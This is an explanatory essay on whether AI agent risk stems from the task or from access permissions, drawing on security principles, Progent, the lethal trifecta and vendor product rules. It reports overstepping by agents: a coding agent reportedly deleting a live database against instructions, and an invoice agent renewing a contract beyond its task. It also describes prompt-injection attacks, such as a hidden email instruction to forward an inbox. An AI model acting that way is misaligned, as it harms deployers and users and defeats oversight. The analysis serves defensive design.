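# Is AI agent risk a property of the task or of the access configuration?

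## Agents, tasks and access: the background

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, update records and make payments. A chatbot's mistake usually does damage only if a person acts on it, but an agent can do damage directly, for example by deleting a file, paying the wrong supplier or publishing a private document. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records that in July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

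People disagree about where the risk from AI agents comes from. Some trace it to the task, meaning what someone asks the agent to achieve, whatever means it has. On this view, deleting old records is dangerous whoever does it. Others trace it to the access configuration, the settings that determine what an agent can do. An agent without permission to delete records cannot delete them, whatever its task. A third view is that neither explains much alone and that the agent's behavior also matters, since two agents with the same task and permissions may act differently. A company should keep agents away from certain tasks if the risk comes from the task, but can assign almost any task and focus on permissions if it comes from access.

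### How an agent acts

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, to reach a goal that a user has set. An agent consists of a language model, its instructions, often a memory, a set of tools, and controls that limit what the model can do with those tools.

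The model by itself only produces text, and it acts through tool calls. The deployer (the person or company that puts the agent to work) sends the model a request along with a description of each tool. The model responds with a call, a structured piece of text which, in the format of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, contains an identifier, the tool's name and its inputs. The deployer's own code reads the call and runs the matching function. It then sends the model the result together with the original request and the call, as OpenAI's *Function calling* describes. The model either gives a final answer or makes another call, and an agent works by repeating this loop many times.

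A tool call that the model proposes takes effect only when code executes it, and that code can refuse the call or hold it until a person approves. The code is not always the deployer's. Anthropic runs some tools on its own servers, in an internal loop that returns to the deployer only at certain points, so the deployer usually can't inspect each of those calls before it runs.

### What access consists of

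The access configuration for a database consists mostly of a tool, a credential and some permissions. The tool determines which kinds of call the agent can make. The credential, a password or key, determines which account the tool connects as, and the permissions determine what the database lets that account do. The permissions can be broader than the tool's purpose requires. For example, a tool called "look up customer" may connect with an administrator's key, in which case only the tool's own code prevents the agent from doing anything an administrator can do.

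A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching anything outside it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a series of nested limits: a sandbox for the running program, then isolated files, network restrictions, caps on how often the agent may call a service, and finally a budget. Tighter limits reduce both the damage one action can do and what the agent can get done. The traditional compromise is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its job needs.

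An approval gate is a point at which an action waits for a person's consent. IMDA describes arrangements that range from a person approving every action, to a person approving only critical steps, such as deleting a database, to people at most auditing the agent's actions afterwards.

An agent's instructions do not count as part of its access. An instruction such as "Never touch the live database" may well change what the model proposes, but it cannot block a deletion that the model proposes anyway. IMDA relies on the same distinction when it advises companies to enforce approvals through system-level controls where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit that exists only in its prompt.

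The last element is the environment, which is the files, databases, services and people that the agent's actions can affect. Permission settings cannot control some aspects of it, such as whether a recent backup exists or whether a customer opens a mistaken email before the correction arrives.

### Hazard, risk and irreversibility

Safety engineers had settled terms for much of this long before agents existed. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write product standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A customer table with no backup is a hazard even when nobody opens it. The risk also depends on how often anything comes near the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and whether anyone could avoid or limit the harm. ISO/IEC assume that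 some risk, called residual risk, always remains after safeguards are in place. Their definition of harm covers damage to people's health, property and the natural environment. For agents, it also needs to cover the exposure of private information, which may damage none of these.

How serious a mistake is depends largely on whether it can be undone and how far it spreads. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo with the means available. Scope of effect is the number of systems, records or people that one action can change. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, treats both as conditions under which an action takes place, separate from what the action delivers. It also lists how much other people and systems depend on the thing affected, which a simple count can miss. For example, a company-wide email template is only one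 file, but an error in it reaches everyone who uses it.

Reversibility is a poor measure of severity. A typo in a printed brochure is permanent but trivial, while a mistaken payment can be returned after a month and still leave the payer unable to pay wages in the meantime. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) distinguishes the two in its formal scale of reversibility. It also distinguishes reversibility from permission, since permission to call a tool does not show whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

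### A formula for expected loss

One line of arithmetic puts these pieces together:

Expected loss per run = P(harmful attempt, given task, environment and agent) × P(the attempt takes effect, given access) × the loss left after recovery

A run is one complete execution of the task, and P stands for probability. The first term covers what the agent tries to do, and the second covers whether the attempt changes anything. The last term is the average damage that remains after people have restored what they can, so it depends on both irreversibility and scope of effect. If a run could go wrong in several ways, we calculate the product for each and add them up.

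The two probabilities have a precedent in computer security. Under the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessors estimate how likely an attack or accident is to occur, then how likely it is to do harm once it has occurred, and combine the two. NIST doesn't prescribe a formula for combining them.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula for agent risk from the way banks estimate losses on loans. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity after recovery and by its "blast radius", the exposure that the action can reach. The probability grows with the number of steps in the job. If each step has a chance h of a harmful action, a run of T steps has a chance of 1 − (1 − h)^T of containing at least one, so a 0.4% chance per step becomes about 4.7% over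 twelve steps. Access has no separate factor in their formula, but it affects risk through blast radius and the safeguards around the agent. Giving access its own term makes the disagreement about task and access easier to see.

People who locate the risk in access mostly focus on the second term and the part of the loss that depends on how much a credential gives access to. People who locate it in the task focus on the first term, and also on the loss when the job consists of actions that can't be undone. The third account concerns the word "agent" in the first term. It also casts doubt on whether the terms can be neatly separated, because an agent that is refused and then searches for another credential changes the second term by its own conduct.

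Multiplying the average of each term also understates expected loss when the terms rise together. Nagaraj and Lee simulated half a million customer sessions of twelve steps each, with 3% of the sessions under attack, for example by prompt injection, which hides instructions in content an agent reads. In the attacked sessions, harmful actions were more likely, recovery was less likely and the damage spread wider. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers for illustration. Because the terms can rise together, it is safer to work out the loss for attacked and ordinary sessions separately. They also argue that no defensible exchange rate turns an exposed customer record into dollars, so loss may have to stay a list, with one line for each kind of harm.

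### The customer database

Take the task "tidy up the customer database". The wording is vague, so the agent has to decide what counts as clutter, and one plausible mistake is to take dormant customers for dead records and delete them. Suppose that the agent attempts this equally often whatever access it has. (Whether real agents behave so steadily is a matter for experiment.)

With read-only access, the deletion fails. The second term drops close to zero, but so does the amount of tidying, since the agent can only return a list of rows it would remove. The agent can still leak data it reads if it has a way to send it out. The read-only limit also has to be a real permission at the database. A filter that lets through any query beginning with SELECT, the usual command for reading, gives less protection than it appears to because, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, functions inside such a query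 matter too.

An agent working on a test copy can delete rows, but nobody relies on them, so the only loss is the time it takes to make another copy. However, if the copy holds real names and addresses, a leak from it is as bad as a leak from the original. Somebody will also eventually want the tidied data in the live system, and if nobody checks it first, the dormant customers' records will be lost at that point.

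On the live database with backups, the attempt almost certainly takes effect, so the outcome depends on whether the data can be recovered. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the ability to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the changed state. Last night's backup does not include this morning's orders, so restoring it loses them unless staff merge them back in. If a customer has meanwhile called and been told she has no account, restoring the backup does not undo that. The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent whose credential can delete both the table and its copies could leave the company with nothing to restore.

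On the live database without backups, the loss is everything the agent deleted except what staff can rebuild from invoices and old emails. Suppose the agent makes this mistake in one run out of 200, whether or not there are backups, and that fixing it costs $2,000 with backups and $400,000 without them. The expected loss per run is then $10 with backups and $2,000 without them.

In the following examples, access stays fixed and only the task changes. The agent has full write permission on the live database, which is backed up, and it can send email. If the task is to count customers by country, the agent has no reason to write anything, so the first term, the chance of a harmful attempt, falls to almost nothing even though the agent could delete every row. Correcting one customer's postcode requires one change to one row. "Delete every customer who has not ordered for two years" requires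 deletion, and the danger is that the agent selects the wrong customers. One misread date format might delete half the table. If the task is to write to all customers about new prices, the backup doesn't help, because nobody can unsend the messages. A change of task can therefore alter the loss after recovery as well as the chance of a harmful attempt.

In a well-run company, an agent's task and its access would not vary so freely. Under least privilege, the company would not give full write permission to an agent that only counts customers. But an agent that tidies records needs some permission to change them, so the task determines the minimum access.

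### Cause, prediction and decision

Arguments about task and access often run three questions together, and a view can be right about one of them and wrong about another.

Finding the cause of an incident means asking what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the agent has deleted the dormant customers' records from the live database. The records would still be there if the agent had held a read-only credential, if its task had been to count customers, or if it had stopped to ask what "tidy" meant. The access, the task and the agent's failure to ask are each causes in the ordinary sense, so evidence that access was a cause does not rule out the task as another. Kumar and colleagues call agent failures "system failures" on the similar grounds that the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority.

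Whether the task or the access configuration better predicts incidents depends on which runs one compares. If every agent in a company has the same administrator credentials, access cannot predict which runs go wrong, because it never varies. The task may predict this, even though no agent could have deleted anything without those credentials. Across companies whose agents do similar jobs with very different permissions, access could be the better predictor. Prediction also requires a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry lacks this count and has no matched systems for comparison, so it cannot be used to estimate failure rates or causal effects.

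What a deployer should change depends on cost and on what the deployer can control. The best change may not address the cause of the harm. In the example, adding a backup cut the expected loss from $2,000 to $10, although the lack of a backup did not cause the deletion. The vague wording of the task may be the most obvious cause, but an agent with clearer instructions would still be able to delete. For products, ISO/IEC put designs that remove the hazard or reduce the risk first, then guards, then information for users, because even well-designed guards can fail and people may not follow information. Applied to agents, that order would put working on a test copy first, an approval gate second and a warning in the prompt third.

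## The case that risk lies in the access configuration

The access view comes from computer security. For half a century, security engineers have assumed that programs contain errors and that some users will exploit them, so they limit what each program can do. On this view, someone who deploys an agent should expect the model to make bad choices and should limit its access so those choices can't do much damage.

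### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The classic statement of least privilege, in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), covers users as well as programs. They meant the principle mainly to limit the damage from "an accident or error", so it was never only a defense against attackers. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

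Several of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles reappear in today's advice about agents. One is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Users soon complain if an administrator forgets to permit something, but nobody notices a forgotten prohibition because everything seems to work. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access and, where feasible, to require two keys, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes. An approval gate is a two-key system in which a person holds the second key.

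*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident that a simple permission check failed to prevent. At Tymshare, a computing company, the compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, found that it could, and let it overwrite the records.

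The compiler was a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. It had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to indicate which it was using for each file. Hardy traced the fault to a change in access. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the company gave the compiler permission to write in that directory.

Narrower permissions alone would not have solved the problem. If the compiler could write only to the statistics file, a user could still have named that file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, so a user with no right to the billing file could not direct output to it.

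An agent that reads email is in much the same position as the compiler. It has its owner's authority over the inbox, but strangers write some of the text it acts on. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that this is hard to fix inside the model because the owner's request and the stranger's email arrive as one sequence of text, and models can't reliably tell which instructions deserve more weight. Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this.

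### An upper bound on harm

The central argument for the access view is that an agent acts on other systems only through its tool calls, so it can directly cause only the harm that those calls make possible. The access configuration therefore limits the harm, and the limit is the same whether the model makes a mistake or is under an attacker's control. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) argues that even a perfectly aligned model can do something dangerous if nothing around it limits its actions, and that an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing if the system refuses the action.

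In the terms of the earlier formula, let L_max be the largest loss that the agent's access makes possible in one run. Then:

Expected loss per run ≤ P(a harmful action takes effect) × L_max ≤ L_max

This is appealing because a deployer can calculate L_max without predicting what the model will do. Permissions are much easier to inspect than model behavior, since nobody can list every way a model might misread a request, and test results for one model may not hold for its successor.

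OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses a related measure called the maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. If an agent reads customer files and drafts replies for a person to send, the approval step limits what the agent can send. But the agent has already read the files, and it may have another permitted way to pass on what it read.

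The bound is only as accurate as the inventory it is based on. In an example from Saltzer and Schroeder, finding out whether a user named O'Hara can access a file requires checking O'Hara's permissions, whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, and whether O'Hara can change who may change them. Likewise, if an agent can read a file that contains an administrator's password, L_max must account for everything the administrator can do.

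The size of the bound also depends on the environment. In the customer database example, backups made the same deletion far less damaging, though the agent's permissions were identical. The bound doesn't cover harm caused by people acting on what the agent tells them. An agent with read-only access might wrongly report that a supplier has changed its bank account, and an employee might then send the next payment to a stranger.

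Most importantly, the bound doesn't measure how likely harm is below it. Suppose two agents can each pay out at most $5,000 per run. One wrongly pays the full amount once in 10,000 runs, and the other once in 20. The expected loss is 50 cents per run for the first agent and $250 for the second. A low bound makes this difference tolerable. But if the job is to transfer $2 million at a time, the bound can't be lower than that, and the deployer has to ask how often the agent gets it wrong.

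### How a deployer narrows access

A deployer setting up an agent to pay approved invoices might start by giving it an account separate from any employee's, with no permissions. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends adding only the permissions each task requires, using logs of what the agent has accessed. It warns against the easier habit of widening permissions whenever the agent hits an error and never revoking them.

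The next control is a tool allowlist, which names the tools the agent may call and excludes the rest. This agent needs to read invoices and purchase orders and submit payments, but it does not need to edit suppliers' bank details. Each tool should also be narrow. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives the example of an agent that has to write a file. A tool that runs any command would work, but it would also let the agent do almost anything else on the machine, so a tool that only writes files is safer.

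Limits on arguments restrict the details of each call. The payment tool might accept only suppliers on an approved list, and only amounts that match a purchase order and stay under $5,000. OpenAI advises companies to put such limits as close as possible to the effect, which here means in the payment system itself. The total also needs a limit, since 40 wrong payments of just under $5,000 add up to nearly $200,000.

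The agent also needs credentials. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, a request creates a task token, a digital record of who asked for the work and what it covers. The agent's software exchanges that token for a short-lived credential that works for one system and one kind of action. AWS suggests a lifetime of 15 to 60 minutes. A short lifetime makes a stolen or forgotten credential less useful, but it doesn't restrict what the agent can do while the credential is valid, and a bad payment can take less than a minute. Stopping the agent may not be enough either, because credentials it has already obtained can remain valid.

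The agent also needs a sandbox because, as OpenAI points out, an agent with a command line and unrestricted internet access can bypass the limits on its other tools. For the invoice agent, the sandbox might allow connections only to the invoice and payment systems.

Separate test and live accounts let the deployer watch the agent work before it handles real money. The test account contains invented suppliers and no live credentials, so even a badly confused agent can't make a real payment from it. For the live agent, AWS recommends a permission boundary, a separate maximum that still applies if somebody later loosens the agent's own permissions.

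All of these limits together can still let through a payment that nobody wanted. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent detects that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but renewing the subscription means entering into a contract, which was not part of the agent's task. OpenAI's solution is to require separate approval for new commitments. That would work, but somebody has to foresee the problem to write the rule. Rashidi found no access-control paper in the survey that deals with actions like this, which are meant to help but fall outside the task.

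### Progent, a policy checker for tool calls

Writing separate limits for every task would take a lot of work. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) automates much of it with a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy.

A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under conditions on the tool's arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern, and a rule can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". A rule can also specify whether Progent responds to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an error message so that the agent can try something else. For each call, Progent applies the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules, and it blocks any call that no rule covers. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy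 always gets the same result.

In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace chat service. (The user's Slack name is also "alice".) By the time the agent has read the messages, its policy amounts to this:

```
allow search_emails   when sender = "alice@gmail.com"
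                      and subject = "TODOs for the week"
allow get_slack_info
allow read_emails     when recent = 20
allow send_slack_msg  when to = "alice"
```

One of the 20 messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the agent obeys and tries to send an email, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows that tool. The agent then posts the summary to Slack as planned.

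A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, which Shi and colleagues assume is honest. It also revises the policy as the agent learns more. The revisions are the weak point, because the model may have to read the attacker's text to make them. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning it allows nothing the old policy didn't. Any other change is an expansion. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions, checks every tool and every possible combination of arguments. Narrowings take effect immediately, while expansions need approval.

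In the example, the agent could at first only search for Alice's email. Adding the other three tools expanded its access, and restricting Slack messages to "alice" after the agent had looked up the name narrowed it. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This formalizes the upper-bound argument, since only an approver can raise the bound.

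Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. For agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel booking and office work. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, already resisted most of the attacks on AgentDojo, and Progent reduced the share that succeeded from 6.8% to 0.5%.

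In the main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. This made the tests hard, but the 1.0% rate therefore doesn't measure the formal guarantee, which depends on someone being able to refuse an expansion. The rate was low mostly because the language model wrote sensible policies. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

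*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hostile text could lead an earlier version of Progent to relax its own limits, and that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies. The comparison step in the current version largely answers the first criticism, if the approver is careful. The second still applies because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, a vague request or a mistaken approval can produce a policy that is too broad. According to Rashidi, every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address errors in the policy.

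Progent also can't stop harm done through allowed calls. Under the policy above, the agent can't email the inbox to anyone, whether by mistake or under attack, but it can post a summary that leaves out the one urgent message. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because the user had asked it to book a hotel. The attack rates also don't show how often Progent would stop an honest mistake.

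### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some rules are based only on an agent's combination of access, so applying them doesn't require estimating how the model will behave. The best known is Willison's "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Willison advises people who combine tools from different sources never to let one agent have all three. Filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks don't reassure Willison, since a malicious instruction can be phrased in endless ways.

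An email agent that reads its owner's whole inbox, tidies it and sends replies has the full trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Anyone can email it instructions to forward the owner's password-reset emails. Removing any one of the three elements blocks the theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as by having a person approve its actions. Because the third property includes changing things, the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. Meta applies it to an email agent in three ways, shown below with some mistakes each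 version would still permit.

| Version of the email agent | How it blocks the theft | What can still go wrong without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Reads mail only from trusted senders | The attacker's message never reaches the model | The agent deletes the wrong folder or sends a private file to the wrong person |
| Has no access to sensitive data, for example because it works in a test environment | There is nothing private to steal | The agent sends real people messages that make no sense, if the test environment allows outgoing mail |
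| Sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | The stolen data can't reach the attacker | The agent sends a salary list to a trusted colleague who shouldn't see it |

The version that reads only trusted mail shows most clearly what these rules miss. If the owner asks the agent to clear out old newsletters and it deletes a folder of tax receipts, it has still complied with both rules, because it read no untrusted content. The trifecta doesn't cover deletion, so an agent that can erase the whole inbox but can't send anything passes that test.

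The same gap appears in one of Meta's examples, a coding agent that changes live company systems with little human involvement. The agent satisfies the Rule of Two as long as its inputs are trustworthy, but even without an attack, a mistake by the agent could be very expensive. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

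In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison also objected to Meta's diagram of the Rule of Two, which marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". That combination can do harm even without access to private data. For instance, a message planted by an attacker could make the agent send abuse to strangers in its owner's name.

### How OWASP and Microsoft state the view

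OWASP's account of "excessive agency" is broader, because it covers damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", such as an attack, a badly written prompt or a weak model. OWASP traces the vulnerability to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. In its example, an assistant that only needs to summarize email uses a tool that can also send it, and a malicious message tricks the assistant into forwarding private information. The developer could choose a tool that only reads mail, connect it with a read-only credential, or require the user to press "send". The read-only credential would also have prevented the assistant from deleting the tax receipts.

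Excessive agency was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models, and the security company Akamai reports that it is third on the August 2026 list. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes the advice of the project's leaders: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They advise developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

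However, OWASP attributes some agent risk to causes other than access. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which presents its separate list for agents, includes an entry for "rogue agents" that covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, with the Replit incident as the example. Another entry concerns confident explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. If that happens often, an approval gate limits harm less than it appears to.

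Microsoft's July 2026 guidance focuses on how an agent's access grows. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because the job only requires reading. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds and grants it more write access than necessary, and nobody revisits the decision. Access also accumulates across systems. Email, files, support tickets and source code may each look low-risk when a team connects them one at a time, but an agent with access to all four can combine them in ways that nobody approved as a whole. Microsoft therefore advises companies to review an agent's total permissions as well as each role.

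Like IMDA, Microsoft warns against relying on prompts instead of hard limits. It recommends roles that match small units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", with separate roles for reading and writing. So even if risk lies in the access configuration, the task still matters because it determines the minimum access the agent needs.

### Does narrow access make agents useless?

One objection is that people use agents because they can't specify every step in advance. In the case of Alice's email, nobody could have known from the user's request that the agent would need Slack, so an agent confined to its first policy would have failed. Controls that get in the way of legitimate work may also push users towards tools with less oversight, as OpenAI warns. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same danger in 1975 and made ease of use one of their design principles.

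Defenders of the access view reply that the access a job needs can change during the job. An agent can start with little access and get more when it has a reason to. Microsoft recommends temporary permissions that lapse when the work is finished. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that would need approval. Precise limits can also be less disruptive than crude ones. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defense that removes whole tools before the agent starts. That defense stopped fewer attacks and disrupted more ordinary work, because it could only allow or block a tool entirely.

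This reply is convincing for jobs like paying invoices, where the same few actions recur and a company can refine the limits over time, but less so for long, open-ended work. At a rate of 6%, a job with 200 policy updates would interrupt somebody 12 times, and people who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Meta concedes that some useful agents, such as those that run in the background, don't fit well with human approval.

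Even when a task is open-ended, an agent can often do part of it with narrow access. If a developer asks an agent to find out why a website is slow, nobody can predict which files and logs it will need. But it can do most of the investigation with read-only access, provided the sandbox keeps secrets out of reach and blocks outside connections. The developer can then review one proposed fix instead of approving every step.

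## The case that risk lies in the task

An agent that pays suppliers must be able to make payments, however carefully the deployer narrows the rest of its access. People who trace risk to the task agree that access limits what an agent can do, but they point out that the task determines how tight the limit can be. The principle of least privilege itself refers to the task. OpenAI, for example, tells developers whose agents operate a browser or desktop to keep access "limited to what the task needs".

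### The minimum-access argument

Let M(t) be the minimum access for task t, meaning the smallest set of tool calls an agent must be able to make to finish it. If there are several ways to do the task, M(t) is the set that could do the least damage. Any access A that is enough to finish the task then makes at least as much damage possible:

L_max(A) ≥ L_max(M(t))

The access view treats L_max, the largest possible loss in one run, as an upper limit on expected loss. The task determines how low that limit can go.

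The floor varies enormously between tasks:

| Task | Minimum access | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a report | Read one file and return text to the user | The summary misstates something, which does harm only if somebody relies on it |
| Issue refunds | Look up orders and refund up to the price paid | The agent refunds customers who are owed nothing |
| Move a live website to a new server | Change the address that the company's domain name points to | The agent enters the wrong address and the site goes offline |

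Suppose a shop has 10,000 orders that customers can still return, at an average price of $60. An agent that can refund any of them could pay out $600,000. A daily cap of $3,000 greatly reduces that, but the cap can't be lower than the refunds the shop owes. If a faulty batch of kettles brings in $9,000 of valid claims in one day, the shop has to raise the cap or leave customers waiting.

The website task needs far fewer permissions because the agent only has to change one setting, but that setting controls whether anyone can reach the business. Other computers store the wrong address for a while, so some visitors may still be unable to reach the site after someone corrects the mistake. A short list of permissions can therefore have a very large L_max.

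The minimum access can't be any smaller without making the agent unnecessary. To permit only the refunds the shop owes, somebody would first have to work out which ones those are, and an ordinary script could then issue them. The shop uses an agent because nobody has made those decisions yet. For the agent to have anything to decide, its access has to cover the right answer and at least some wrong ones.

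This is the most persuasive part of the argument. It also shows that M(t) depends on what the deployer knows before the run and can shrink during it. A policy checker like Progent could wait until the agent has looked up an order, then limit the refund to that order's price and the card used to pay for it. That would prevent a refund to a stranger's card, but not a refund to a customer who broke the kettle herself. An approval gate could catch that mistake if the approver looks into the claim, but then a person would be making part of the decision and the agent would no longer be doing the whole task.

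### Harm within legitimate authority

An agent can pay the wrong recipient using only the permission its job requires. Suppose the invoice agent from the previous section deals with two suppliers, Harlow Ltd and Harlow Services. Both are on the approved list, and each has an open purchase order for $4,800. Only Harlow Ltd has delivered anything, but the agent pays Harlow Services.

None of the controls on the agent would have stopped this payment. The agent used its own account and a tool on its allowlist. The supplier was approved, the amount matched a purchase order and stayed under the $5,000 limit, and the credential had not expired. The same call would have been correct if Harlow Services had been the supplier that delivered.

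Hardy's compiler failed differently, by mixing up two sources of authority. The invoice agent has only one, from the company that wanted the bill paid. A capability to pay approved suppliers would have allowed the same payment.

The company could prevent this particular mistake by adding a rule that the payment system must find a delivery record before it releases money. But the agent would still decide other things within its permissions, such as whether the delivered goods match the order, and it could get those wrong too. Each new rule handles part of the agent's job. For routine invoices, a company might keep adding rules until the agent has very little left to decide, which supports the access view. This is much harder for a job such as negotiating with a supplier over a late delivery.

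The argument shows that any set of permissions that allows the work also allows some harm, but not that this harm is common, because permissions don't indicate how often an agent makes mistakes.

### Inherently safer design

Chemical engineers have long had to choose between controlling a hazard and removing it. In 1974, an explosion killed 28 people at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, that held a large amount of hot, flammable liquid. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, argued that engineers put too much effort into controlling such stocks and too little into asking whether they needed them. He summed up the idea in the title of a 1978 article, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*.

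The approach became known as inherently safer design. Engineers first try to use less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so that there are fewer ways to make a mistake. They add alarms and relief valves afterwards, just as guards come later in ISO/IEC's order.

For agents, the strictest version is to not delegate some tasks. If nobody asks an agent to pay suppliers, it needs no payment tool, and nobody can set that tool's limits incorrectly. A milder version changes the task so that it requires less access. The agent might prepare a list of payments for an accountant to release, or draft a change to the website's address for an engineer to make. The agent still does most of the work, but it no longer needs permission to take the dangerous step.

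Kletz's principle can also support the access view. An agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, so when it has access its task doesn't require, the principle favors removing the access and keeping the task. It favors changing or withholding the task only when the task itself requires the dangerous permission.

The analogy with chemicals is also imperfect, because a company that stops using an agent for payments still has to pay its suppliers, whereas a plant that stops storing a flammable liquid no longer has it on site. If an accountant misdirects one payment in 5,000 and the agent misdirects one in 20,000, giving the job to the accountant quadruples the number of misdirected payments. But an agent that misreads a file format might repeat the mistake across hundreds of payments before anyone notices. A company has to compare the frequency and size of mistakes before it can call the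 human option safer.

### Product rules by kind of action

Two major AI companies already restrict their browser agents by what an action does as well as by where the agent can go. The August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, in which users approve each action, let an automatic safety check review the actions, or skip approvals entirely. In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorizations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website.

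Claude may not take certain other actions even with the user's permission. These include making purchases, executing trades, creating accounts, permanently deleting files or messages, and modifying system files. The list also includes "completing instructions from emails or web content", which is defined by where an instruction comes from rather than what the action does. Taken literally, this rule would prohibit the job in Shi and colleagues' example of Alice's email.

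According to OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent, which works in a remote browser, needs the user's confirmation before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment. Examples include making a payment and confirming a booking. So ChatGPT may make a payment once the user agrees, while Claude in Chrome may not make one at all.

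OpenAI also keeps permission to visit a website separate from approval for consequential actions. A user can allow the agent onto every site and still have to confirm a payment. This is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't think access to a site settles what the agent should do there. OpenAI similarly advises developers to treat typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, even before anyone presses "submit".

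The rules have changed quickly. When Anthropic began testing its browser agent in August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the agent would ask before making a purchase. Anthropic now forbids purchases. In June 2026, Anthropic still allowed permanent deletions with the user's permission, but by the end of August it had banned those too. OpenAI, by contrast, seems to have loosened its rules on payments. According to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*, an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, refused bank transfers at launch. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product, and its current browser agent can make at least some payments after confirmation.

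Two companies treat the same purchase very differently, and one company changed its mind about deletions within three months, which would be odd if the task alone determined the risk. The companies' rules probably also depend on their views of how reliable their agents are, how often attackers target them and how much inconvenience customers will accept. The rules therefore show which actions the companies worry about, but are weak evidence about which actions cause the most harm.

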